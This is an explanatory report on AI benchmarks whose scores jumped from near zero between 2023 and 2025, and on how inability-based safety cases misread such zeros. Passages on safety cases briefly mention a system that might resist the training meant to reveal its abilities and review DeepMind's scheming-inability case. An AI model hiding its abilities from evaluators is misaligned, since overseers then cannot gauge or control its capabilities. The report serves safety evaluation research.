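# AI benchmarks that jumped from near-zero to substantial scores, 2023 to 2025

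## Near-zero scores and the arguments built on them

In 2024 GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test made of grid puzzles that people find easy. That December a preview of o3, a later OpenAI model, scored 75.7% on the same set of puzzles, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the announcement by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

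Several other hard tests moved the same way between 2023 and 2025. For a while every model scored near zero, meaning a few percent or less, which is too low to tell models apart reliably. Then, within one or two model generations, the best score jumped to a large fraction of the test. These jumps matter because people who assess the safety of AI systems rely on test failures. They reason that if a model cannot do something dangerous, nobody needs to ask yet whether it would. Each jump therefore raises two questions. Did anything published beforehand give a warning? And what would someone have concluded just before the jump if they took failure on the test to mean that the model lacked the ability?

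### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A model generation is the step from one major release to the next. The term is loose because companies name models as they please. For example, GPT-4o to o1 to o3 counts as two generations, although all three models first appeared in 2024.

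Most of these tests use all-or-nothing scoring, with one point for a fully correct result and zero for anything else. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) explain that in capture-the-flag hacking exercises, the player has to find a secret string hidden in a target system, and grading is fast because the player either captures the flag or does not. An AI system that finds the security hole but gets the last command wrong receives the same zero as one that never got started. Giving partial credit for incomplete work would separate the two.

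A test on which nearly everyone scores zero cannot distinguish weak test-takers from slightly stronger ones, a problem called a floor effect. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-4, a far stronger model by almost any other measure, still scored near zero. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the report on a competition to beat the benchmark, took the years of low scores as a sign that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. That may have been partly right. But scores would also have stayed low if models were improving in ways that did not yet let them solve whole puzzles, and the scores alone do not distinguish the two cases.

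Scores also depend on what surrounds the model. A language model by itself only produces text, and a scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop of actions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt built one for GPT-4o. It asked the model for thousands of small Python programs per puzzle, ran each program on the example grids, and used the examples to pick out the programs that worked. GPT-4o scored 5% when ARC Prize simply asked it for the answer; with 2,048 programs per puzzle inside Greenblatt's scaffold, the same model scored 43%. (His post *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* gives the higher figure of its title for a different, public set of puzzles and about 8,000 programs each.)

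Such effort is called elicitation, and it includes any prompts, tools, extra training, repeated tries or added computation that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Its effect can be large even among ordinary scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, which call for web browsing and file reading. The choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. That figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The baseline scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions the most capable Anthropic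 model gained the most from the structured ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about only one testing configuration.

Test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering, is the part of elicitation that money buys most directly. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Three months earlier, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) concluded that no single score can describe a system whose compute may vary.

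### The inability argument

The argument from failure to safety can be made formally in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for advanced AI to rest on inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. They do not expect this to last, because systems will eventually become capable enough to cross the relevant capability thresholds.

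Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an inability argument to the claim that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. They break the argument into six claims. One of their own examples, an AI system that survives and copies itself on the internet while it accumulates money, shows how the claims fit together:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could cause an unacceptable outcome. Here the strategy is self-sustaining replication online.
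2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, safe tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategy. Here the task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online piecework, using a browser.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training on the tasks themselves, for instance on demonstrations by people.
4. Fine-tuning reliably elicits whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
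5. The system will go on failing them for the whole deployment, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

Clymer and colleagues include François Chollet's 2019 work, which introduced the ARC puzzles, in their list of existing tests of dangerous capabilities, under general reasoning. So for ARC, at least, the connection to safety arguments is more than an analogy.

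A near-zero score is direct evidence that a system fails certain tasks under certain conditions. The choice of strategies and proxy tasks rests on expert judgement, and people are unlikely to mistake the score for evidence about that choice. They can more easily assume, without separate evidence, that the testers elicited the system's abilities well and that the failure will persist.

An inability argument needs much more elicitation than a benchmark run normally provides. Even fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which Clymer and colleagues call the current gold standard, can miss an ability. The model may do the task in a way the demonstrations don't contain, the training may fail for technical reasons, the demonstrations may be too few or too alike, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Ordinary leaderboard scores involve less elicitation than this. ARC Prize deliberately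 gave every model the same baseline prompt to measure it without optimisation. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it makes GPT-4o's 5% a poor premise for an inability argument, as the 43% from Greenblatt's method shows. Goemans and colleagues, who offer a template inability case for hacking, say that elicitation should ideally continue until no known approach would predictably yield a large gain. By that standard, the 5% stopped being evidence of inability once Greenblatt published his method.

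Persistence is harder still to show, because part of the evidence lies in the future. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers monitor abilities after release, forecast them from trends in training compute, and demonstrate a margin of safety by using component tasks and easier versions to show that the system is far from the dangerous ability. The illustrative safety case in Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts, plus a set amount of extra training. Once a system has used up the buffer, its developer has to write a new case. The right size for a buffer is not obvious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded assessment of companies' safety policies, notes that models trained to reason at length make it harder to estimate, since users can often improve their performance by giving them more compute.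 A zero under all-or-nothing scoring also can't be used to measure the margin, because a model one step short of success gets the same score as one that is nowhere near it.

An inability argument covers only the system that was tested, so o3's score doesn't refute any claim about GPT-4o. But the 43% came from GPT-4o itself, and in practice verdicts on one model do get carried over to the next. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers found that, under the model card (the document that accompanies a release), if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests stay below it too.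 They also noted that DeepMind is working to build many of the underlying abilities into its products because customers want them. They rated the tests as moderate evidence that the model fails on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks the ability that would matter in deployment.

### Two doubts about a zero

A near-zero score may be due to sampling error. A model with a true success rate of 5.8% would fail 50 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after zero successes in *n* tries. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. That is 6% for 50 tasks, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300.

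A 6% success rate can matter a great deal when retries are possible. A model with a 6% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 71% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again, so 71% is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. The rule of three similarly assumes that tasks are random draws from one population. People pick benchmark tasks by hand and often take many from the same source, so the uncertainty interval should be wider than the one the rule gives.

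Small scores above zero have the same problem. Treating GPT-4o's 5% as 5 successes on 100 puzzles gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%, so its lead over Google's Gemini 1.5, which scored 4.5%, is well within sampling error. But sampling error cannot explain a large jump, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would almost never score 5%.

The other doubt is that the model, or the elicitation, will change, and testing more tasks does not reduce it. If ARC Prize had tested GPT-4o on 10,000 puzzles, it would have measured the plain-prompt score to within half a percentage point, but it would have learned nothing more about how a program-writing scaffold or the next OpenAI model would do. Error bars on a benchmark score cover only the uncertainty from sampling. A narrow interval around zero therefore applies to one configuration on one date, though a reader may take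 it for confidence about the ability.

### Testing the argument in hindsight

Anyone who already knows that a score jumped tends to see warnings throughout the earlier record. A review can limit this by fixing a date shortly before each jump and listing only the scores, partial results and elicitation attempts published by then. It then states the verdict that the short form of the inability argument (the model fails, so it lacks the ability) would have reached from that list, and only then considers what the next systems scored and how soon. If the list contains a warning signal, such as partial credit, the probability a model assigned to correct answers, or success on subtasks, the lead time is the interval between the signal's publication and the jump. It also matters whether the fuller argument, which adds requirements on elicitation and persistence, would have supported the same verdict.

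The report by Chollet and colleagues calls ARC-AGI unbeaten as of 5 December 2024, but it is dated 9 January 2025, about three weeks after the o3 announcement. It can therefore serve as evidence about early December, but not as a forecast that anyone could have read at the time. The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December.

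Even when the dates are right, a collection of tests that jumped is biased because it includes only tests on which the short argument did badly. Estimating how often a near-zero score is followed by another one requires counting the tests that stayed low as well.

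## How progress can hide beneath a zero score

Most hard benchmark tasks take several steps, and all-or-nothing scoring counts only the end result. Fixing a bug means finding the right file, understanding the fault, and changing the code without breaking the rest of the program. A model can get better at each of these steps while its score stays at zero.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has *r* steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *q*, provided the earlier steps went right. The probability that it completes the whole task is then

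P = q^r

Zhao and Ren (2026) use this formula in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* to explain how steady progress can look like a threshold. The middle column below shows its results for a ten-step task. The last column is for a model that can notice a mistake and retry the step once.

| Success at each step (*q*) | Ten-step task | Ten-step task, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
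| 0.70 | 2.8% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 98% |

Raising per-step reliability from 0.5 to 0.7 is a large improvement, but on a benchmark of 100 such tasks it raises the expected number solved only from about 0.1 to about 3, and the better model would still score exactly zero about 6% of the time. A further rise to 0.9 takes the score to 35%. The slope of the curve is *r* × *q*^(*r*−1), so one more percentage point of reliability per step adds about 0.02 percentage points to the score at *q* = 0.5 and almost 4 at *q* = 0.9.

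If the first model in a series failed at 50% of steps and each later generation halved that rate, the models' scores on the ten-step test would be 0.1%, 5.6%, 26% and 52%. The score would jump from near zero to 26% within two generations, even though the failure rate fell by the same factor each time.

The formula can also be used to estimate per-step success, *q*, from a score. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. If each proxy task has ten steps, that corresponds to a *q* of about 0.70, the tenth root of 0.03. The test therefore cannot rule out a model that gets each step right 70% of the time, and the table shows that one good improvement could raise that model's score to 35%. An inability argument needs a margin of safety in *q*, which the score barely reflects.

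### Where the formula breaks

Steps in a real task depend on one another. The formula allows for this if *q* is the chance of getting a step right after the earlier ones went right. But if testers measure each step separately, from a clean starting point, and multiply the results, their estimate can be wrong. A model that misreads a bug report will probably also choose the wrong file and write the wrong fix, so its failures cluster in the same runs and it completes the whole task more often than the product suggests. The product can also be too high, if a long run leaves behind a mess that makes the late steps harder than they were in isolation.

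Averaging *q* over tasks also distorts the result. If a model has *q* = 1 on half of a test's tasks and *q* = 0.5 on the other half, its average *q* is 0.75. For ten-step tasks, the formula then predicts a score of 5.6%, but the model would actually score 50%.

Agents, meaning models that act in a loop with tools, can also recover from errors. An agent that runs its own code can read the error message and try again. If it always notices a failed step and gets one fresh attempt at it, *q* rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and the score on the ten-step task rises from 2.8% to 39%. Real agents miss some of their mistakes and repeat others, so the last column of the table is optimistic, but it shows why a scaffold that adds a feedback loop can raise a score from near zero without a new model.

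A single missing skill can also keep a score at zero. If a model completes each of nine steps in a ten-step task 99% of the time but cannot do the tenth at all, it scores zero, and further progress on the nine changes nothing. When it learns to do the tenth step equally well, its score rises to about 90%. In that case the jump is a real and sudden gain in ability. Measuring the other nine steps would not have predicted when the jump would happen, but it would have shown a safety reviewer that the model lacked only one skill.

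### Partial credit, likelihoods and subtasks

Graders give partial credit by comparing an answer with a reference or by measuring something in the result. The BLEU score counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. On SWE-bench, where models repair real software, a grader could measure the share of previously failing tests that pass after the repair. Examiners in mathematical olympiads give marks for parts of a proof.

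Some graders measure how well an agent did but record only whether it passed. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in which the agent must speed up a slow database query. The test measures how long the new query takes but records only whether the time is under a limit. The paper reports measurements of this kind in 18 of the suite's 89 tasks, but in none of 30 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked part of SWE-bench, because those tests look for a correct end state.

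Partial credit is misleading when the points come from the easy part of the task. A translation can share most of its words with the reference translation and mean the opposite. A code change that makes three of four failing tests pass may need only one more line, or it may rest on a misunderstanding that no small edit would fix.

Measuring the likelihood of the correct answer can detect smaller changes. The tester gives the model a question *x* together with the correct answer *y* and records the probability the model assigns to each successive token (a word or fragment of a word) of *y*. Multiplying these gives p(y|x), the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. Researchers usually report the cross-entropy loss, −ln p(y|x), where lower is better. If the probability of the correct answer rises from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, the model will still fail any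 ordinary test, but the loss falls from 20.7 to 9.2.

The loss can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the task. The Brier score, a relative of the likelihood, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a randomly chosen option scores 1.5 on average. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, half as much, even though it is no better at identifying the correct answer.

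A subtask signal is success on a component or intermediate step. Testers can record how far a model gets in a full run, which measures the formula's *q*, or they can pose each step as a separate question. Separate questions show the model how to divide up the task, so it may answer all of them and still fail the whole task because it would not have found those steps itself. A model may also solve the task without following the official steps. The component tasks that Clymer and colleagues recommend for showing a margin of safety have both weaknesses. The second is more dangerous, because a model that fails an official step may still complete the task without it.

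### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about whether sudden jumps are real before SWE-bench or FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They gathered results for five families of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind and plotted test scores against the computation used to train each model. The models saw a few worked examples in the prompt and had no further training on the task. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores of Google's LaMDA rose in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, an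 exam with 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better.

GPT-3 performed at chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers, who had full access to the model, named its architecture and training objective as possible reasons and suggested trying a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which kept the same general design at 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored above chance.

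Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of tasks on which no model beat chance, and called them candidates for future emergence. The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, and include the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The list appeared two and a half years before the o3 result, but it was a very weak warning, since it gave no dates and also included Sudoku and finding checkmate in one move.

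Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection that scoring rules create the jumps. They computed the cross-entropy loss for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, and in all six the loss was already improving at model sizes where the score was still at chance. This is the hidden progress the formula predicts, but it did not let them predict the size at which the score would take off. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong answers diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. They also re-scored three tasks with several metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU, and the jump appeared in every one.

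Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps come mainly from the scoring rule. Exact-match and accuracy scores turn smooth improvement into a jump, they argued, while smoother metrics applied to the same models show gradual, predictable gains. For example, a sum with one wrong digit earns nothing under exact match, but when they gave credit for individual digits, larger models got steadily more of them right, Quanta Magazine reported. They also argued that some zero scores came from having too few test questions, and they deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks. Other scientists told the magazine that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

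Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a harder problem for the mirage account in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text and with the same design. They compared the models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, rather than by size. Models with equal loss scored alike on 12 test sets, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

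Du and colleagues then repeated the measurement on the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct choice also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was no better than the 0.75 that comes from giving every choice equal probability. So in this experiment, neither metric gave a useful sign of progress before the threshold.

The finding has limits. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, not on the mathematics. The loss threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models, because pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens. Du and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees new thresholds at larger scales.

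Later work has not settled the matter. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the mirage claim and points to discontinuities in modular arithmetic, French–English translation and a task about the periodic table, among others. Wei and colleagues had classified the periodic-table task as improving smoothly, which shows how much these labels depend on judgement. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues on philosophical grounds that emergence is real and that the debate over metrics misses its nature, but his argument offers no way to predict a jump.

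In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained one tiny model, with 3.6 million parameters, on Shakespeare and saw an abrupt shift in its use of vocabulary that the loss curve did not show. A single model this small is weak evidence, but if the effect held more widely, loss would be a poor early signal. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Zhao and Ren treat scoring effects and real changes in what a model has learned as separate mechanisms. They propose telling them apart by comparing several diagnostics across model sizes and training runs while holding prompts fixed.

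Both camps can accept that a flat score may conceal improvement, since Wei and colleagues found this in their own data. They disagree about whether it always does, and the results of Du and colleagues suggest that sometimes it doesn't. These experiments mostly use short questions to compare models that differ in size or amount of training. GPT-4o and o3 also differ in training method and test-time compute, so no single measure of scale captures the change between them.

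### The same runs under different pass marks

Dong and colleagues tested this more directly for recent agents, using ALE-Bench. The benchmark consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the best score on an optimisation problem, so there is always a score to grade. They took existing runs by 141 models with known or estimated release dates, 46 from before the end of 2025 and 95 from later, and scored them under different rules. They then compared each rule's ranking of the models with the models' ratings on the human contest scale, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair alike and about 0 when they are unrelated.

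| Scoring rule | Earlier models with zero on every task | Agreement, earlier models | Later models with zero on every task | Agreement, later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if level with the contest winner | 89% | 0.43 | 73% | 0.61 |
| Pass if level with the median contestant | 9% | 0.89 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Six pass marks per task | 0% | 0.92 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Continuous graded score | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.94 |

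With the pass mark set at the contest winner's score, about 41 of the 46 earlier models scored zero on all 40 tasks. That result alone does not distinguish those models or show any ability in them. With graded scoring, none of them scored zero, and they ranked much as they did by contest rating. Some of that agreement is probably built in, because a model's rating and graded score presumably come from the same contest results.

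The second row shows that a pass mark set at the median contestant, though also all-or-nothing, agrees with the ratings almost as well as graded credit does. The winner's mark worked poorly for the earlier models because it was too far above what they could do. The median mark works poorly for the later models. Five of them pass 39 of the 40 problems, so it can no longer separate the top ten. Dong and colleagues conclude that any single pass mark distinguishes models within only one band of ability, and that raising it only moves the band.

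Their continuous score places a result *J* between a weak baseline and a stronger reference:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

Results below the baseline score zero, and scores are capped at 3. On ALE-Bench, the baseline is a contestant at the bottom quartile and the reference is the median contestant. If the baseline result were 100 and the reference 400, a result of 200 would earn 0.5, because doubling is halfway to quadrupling on a logarithmic scale.

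Graded credit did not help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail scoring already separated the leading models, adding credit above the pass mark made the ranking less clear. Credit below the pass mark, the kind that matters for a benchmark stuck near zero, helped most on SWE-fficiency, where agents try to match an expert's speed-up of real software.

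### When likelihoods are out of reach

A task without a natural quantity to grade might still have a likelihood signal, but outside testers can seldom obtain one for the hardest benchmarks. Developers of closed models rarely release the probabilities. Reasoning models add a mathematical problem. They write a long chain of text *z* before answering, so the chance of a correct answer is a sum over every chain the model might have written:

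P(correct) = Σ_z p(z|x) × p(correct | x, z)

Summing over every possible chain of thought is infeasible. The probability of a correct answer is easy to compute if the model must answer immediately, but the result measures how the model performs without reasoning first.

A problem may also have many correct answers. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so a model may give a tiny probability to the official repair and a large one to an equally good repair that the tester never checked. This affects SWE-bench more than FrontierMath or ARC-AGI-1, whose problems mostly have one accepted answer. Even for ARC, Wei and colleagues computed losses only for six tasks whose scores had already jumped, so their likelihood work offers no early curve.

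Repeated sampling avoids much of this problem. The tester runs the model many times on each task and records the fraction of attempts that succeed. This fraction estimates the sum above, over all chains of reasoning and all acceptable answers, and measuring it requires only the model's outputs and a reliable way to check them. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

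With a single attempt at each of 50 ten-step tasks, the models from the first table with *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7 would have about 0.05 and 1.4 expected successes, too few to tell them apart. With 100 attempts per task, the expected counts are about 5 and 141. To have a 95% chance of at least one success on a given task, the better model needs 105 attempts and the weaker one about 3,070. The cost of running attempts therefore limits how low a success rate this method can detect. It can find a rate of one in a thousand, but not one in a billion. If the model lacks an essential skill, no number of attempts will help.

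Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are too high. Zhao and Ren also warn against applying the formula to an average. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, it will still solve only half with two attempts per task, but the formula gives 75% when applied to the average of 0.5. Testers can avoid this error by reporting successes for each task. The number of FrontierMath problems that a model has solved at least once is a crude version of such a report.

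A system that makes many attempts may produce a correct answer without choosing it as its final answer. With *p* = 0.10, ten independent attempts contain at least one correct answer 65% of the time. If the system then picks the correct one in 88% of those cases, it delivers a correct answer 57% of the time. How much this gap matters depends on the harm. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer learns at once which attempt worked, so a safety case for that threat has to address the 65% figure.

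## SWE-bench: repairing real software, from 2 percent to about 80 percent

In SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, a model has to repair real software. The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers keep and discuss their code. Users file issues to report bugs or request features, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge into the code or reject.

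Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 93,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept the 11,407 merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a request only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

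For each task, the model gets the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the code as it stood before the repair, which averages about 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add. The human patches changed an average of 33 lines. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests that the model never saw. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the human repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human repair, and catch damage to the rest of the program. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes.

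### The first results

No model Jimenez and colleagues tested could read 438,000 lines at once, so they gave each model only some of the files. In the realistic setting, a keyword-search program called BM25 picked the files that best matched the words of the issue. In the other setting, called "oracle", the model received exactly the files that the human programmer had changed. In both settings, the model had one attempt to write a patch from the prompt, and it could not open other files, run the code or correct a mistake.

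| Model | Issues resolved, keyword search | Issues resolved, right files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 1.96% | 4.80% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), random quarter of the tasks | 0.00% | 1.74% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.17% | 0.52% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 3.97% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 3.01% |

Jimenez and colleagues made the two SWE-Llama models by fine-tuning Meta's open CodeLlama for the task on about 10,000 human repairs from other projects. They concluded that the models could resolve only the simplest issues.

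The SWE-bench paper tested GPT-4 on 574 tasks because of the cost, and GPT-4 solved none of them. The grader could apply only 85 of its patches, 59 of them after an automatic repair, so on the other tasks its code never ran. By the rule of three, zero successes in 574 tries puts the upper limit for the true success rate at about 0.5%. Counting only the 85 tasks where the code could be run raises that limit to about 3.5%. A large part of the zero therefore reflects how badly GPT-4 wrote the patch format.

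### The rise

| Date | System | Tasks | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | Original, 2,294 | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Devin | Original, random 570 | 13.86% |
| May 2024 | SWE-agent | Original | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | Best system on the leaderboard | Original | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold | Verified, 500 | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools | Verified | 49% |
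| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a custom scaffold | Verified | 70.2% |
| End of 2025 | Best reported, including Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | About 80% |

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes a test of Devin, the start-up's programming agent. Devin received only the text of each issue and a copy of the code, and had 45 minutes per task. It could look through the files, run the program and its existing tests, and try again. It resolved 79 of 570 tasks, or about 14% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 17%), so sampling error cannot explain the gap from the earlier 1.96%. Of the successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes. In one successful run, Devin copied a faulty suggestion from the issue into the code and corrected it after the tests showed errors, where a model limited to a single attempt would have failed.

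The report also includes an example of how all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial fixes. One issue required the same small addition to every dataset loader in a machine-learning library. Devin made the change correctly in several loaders but missed two, so it scored zero on the task. Cognition did not name the models inside Devin, so outsiders can't tell how much of its gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

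*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open scaffold based on the idea that language models need their own interface, as people need a good code editor. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes its tools: a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks each change for errors, and a search command. With this interface, a model resolved 12.5% of the original SWE-bench tasks.

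### Tasks, scaffolds and models

Three things changed between the first row of that table and the last, and the change in tasks is the easiest to isolate. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company was using SWE-bench to track a risk level for autonomous AI systems, and wanted a cleaner set because it suspected that faulty tasks were making models look weaker than they were. In one task, the issue reports that a library ignores a setting called "copy", but the hidden test passes only if the repaired code prints a particular warning, word for word. The programmers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model never sees.

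OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, three developers to a task. If even one of the three found a serious fault, OpenAI removed the task. This took out 68.3% of them, and OpenAI admits that the rule was probably too strict. From the rest it assembled SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks. (Anthropic later used the hardest of them in its safety decisions.)

GPT-4o with the Agentless scaffold scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on Verified. If Verified is a fair sample of the 31.7% of tasks that survived the review, those tasks contribute about 10.5 of the 16 points. The other 5.5 points must come from the rejected 68.3%, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of the rejected tasks. An easier mix of tasks might also explain part of the doubling, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within each band of difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest. As a rough conversion,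 a score on the original set doubles on Verified, so Claude 2's 1.96% would have been about 4%.

GPT-4's results show most clearly how much the scaffold contributed. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-4's leaderboard scores ranged from 2.7% (8 tasks) with early keyword retrieval to 28.3% (85 tasks) with CodeR, a later scaffold. The 2.7% score came from GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version than the June 2023 GPT-4 that scored 0.00% in October 2023. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% on the original tasks with keyword search, according to the final version of the paper by Jimenez and colleagues. A small part of GPT-4's improvement from zero therefore came from a better model. The rest came from the scaffold, assuming that the CodeR entry used a version similar to GPT-4 Turbo.

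Scaffolds continued to affect scores. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek's model R1-0528 scored 33% on Verified with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. They found that some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each such failure meant failing a task. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes its own runs on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, reports there that it made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly when it re-ran key models.

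Measuring what better models contributed requires runs with the same scaffold. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used such runs in a March 2026 study of five models on 95 Verified tasks. By its counts, 30 patches from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests, compared with 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

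| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: original to Verified | GPT-4o with Agentless | 16% | 33.2% |
| Scaffold: keyword search to CodeR | GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Scaffold: SWE-agent to Agentless | GPT-4o, Verified | 23% | 33.2% |
| Scaffold: standard to custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Verified | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| Model: Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | Keyword search, original tasks | 1.97% | 3.79% |
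| Model: first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One agent scaffold, 95 Verified tasks | 32% | 66% |

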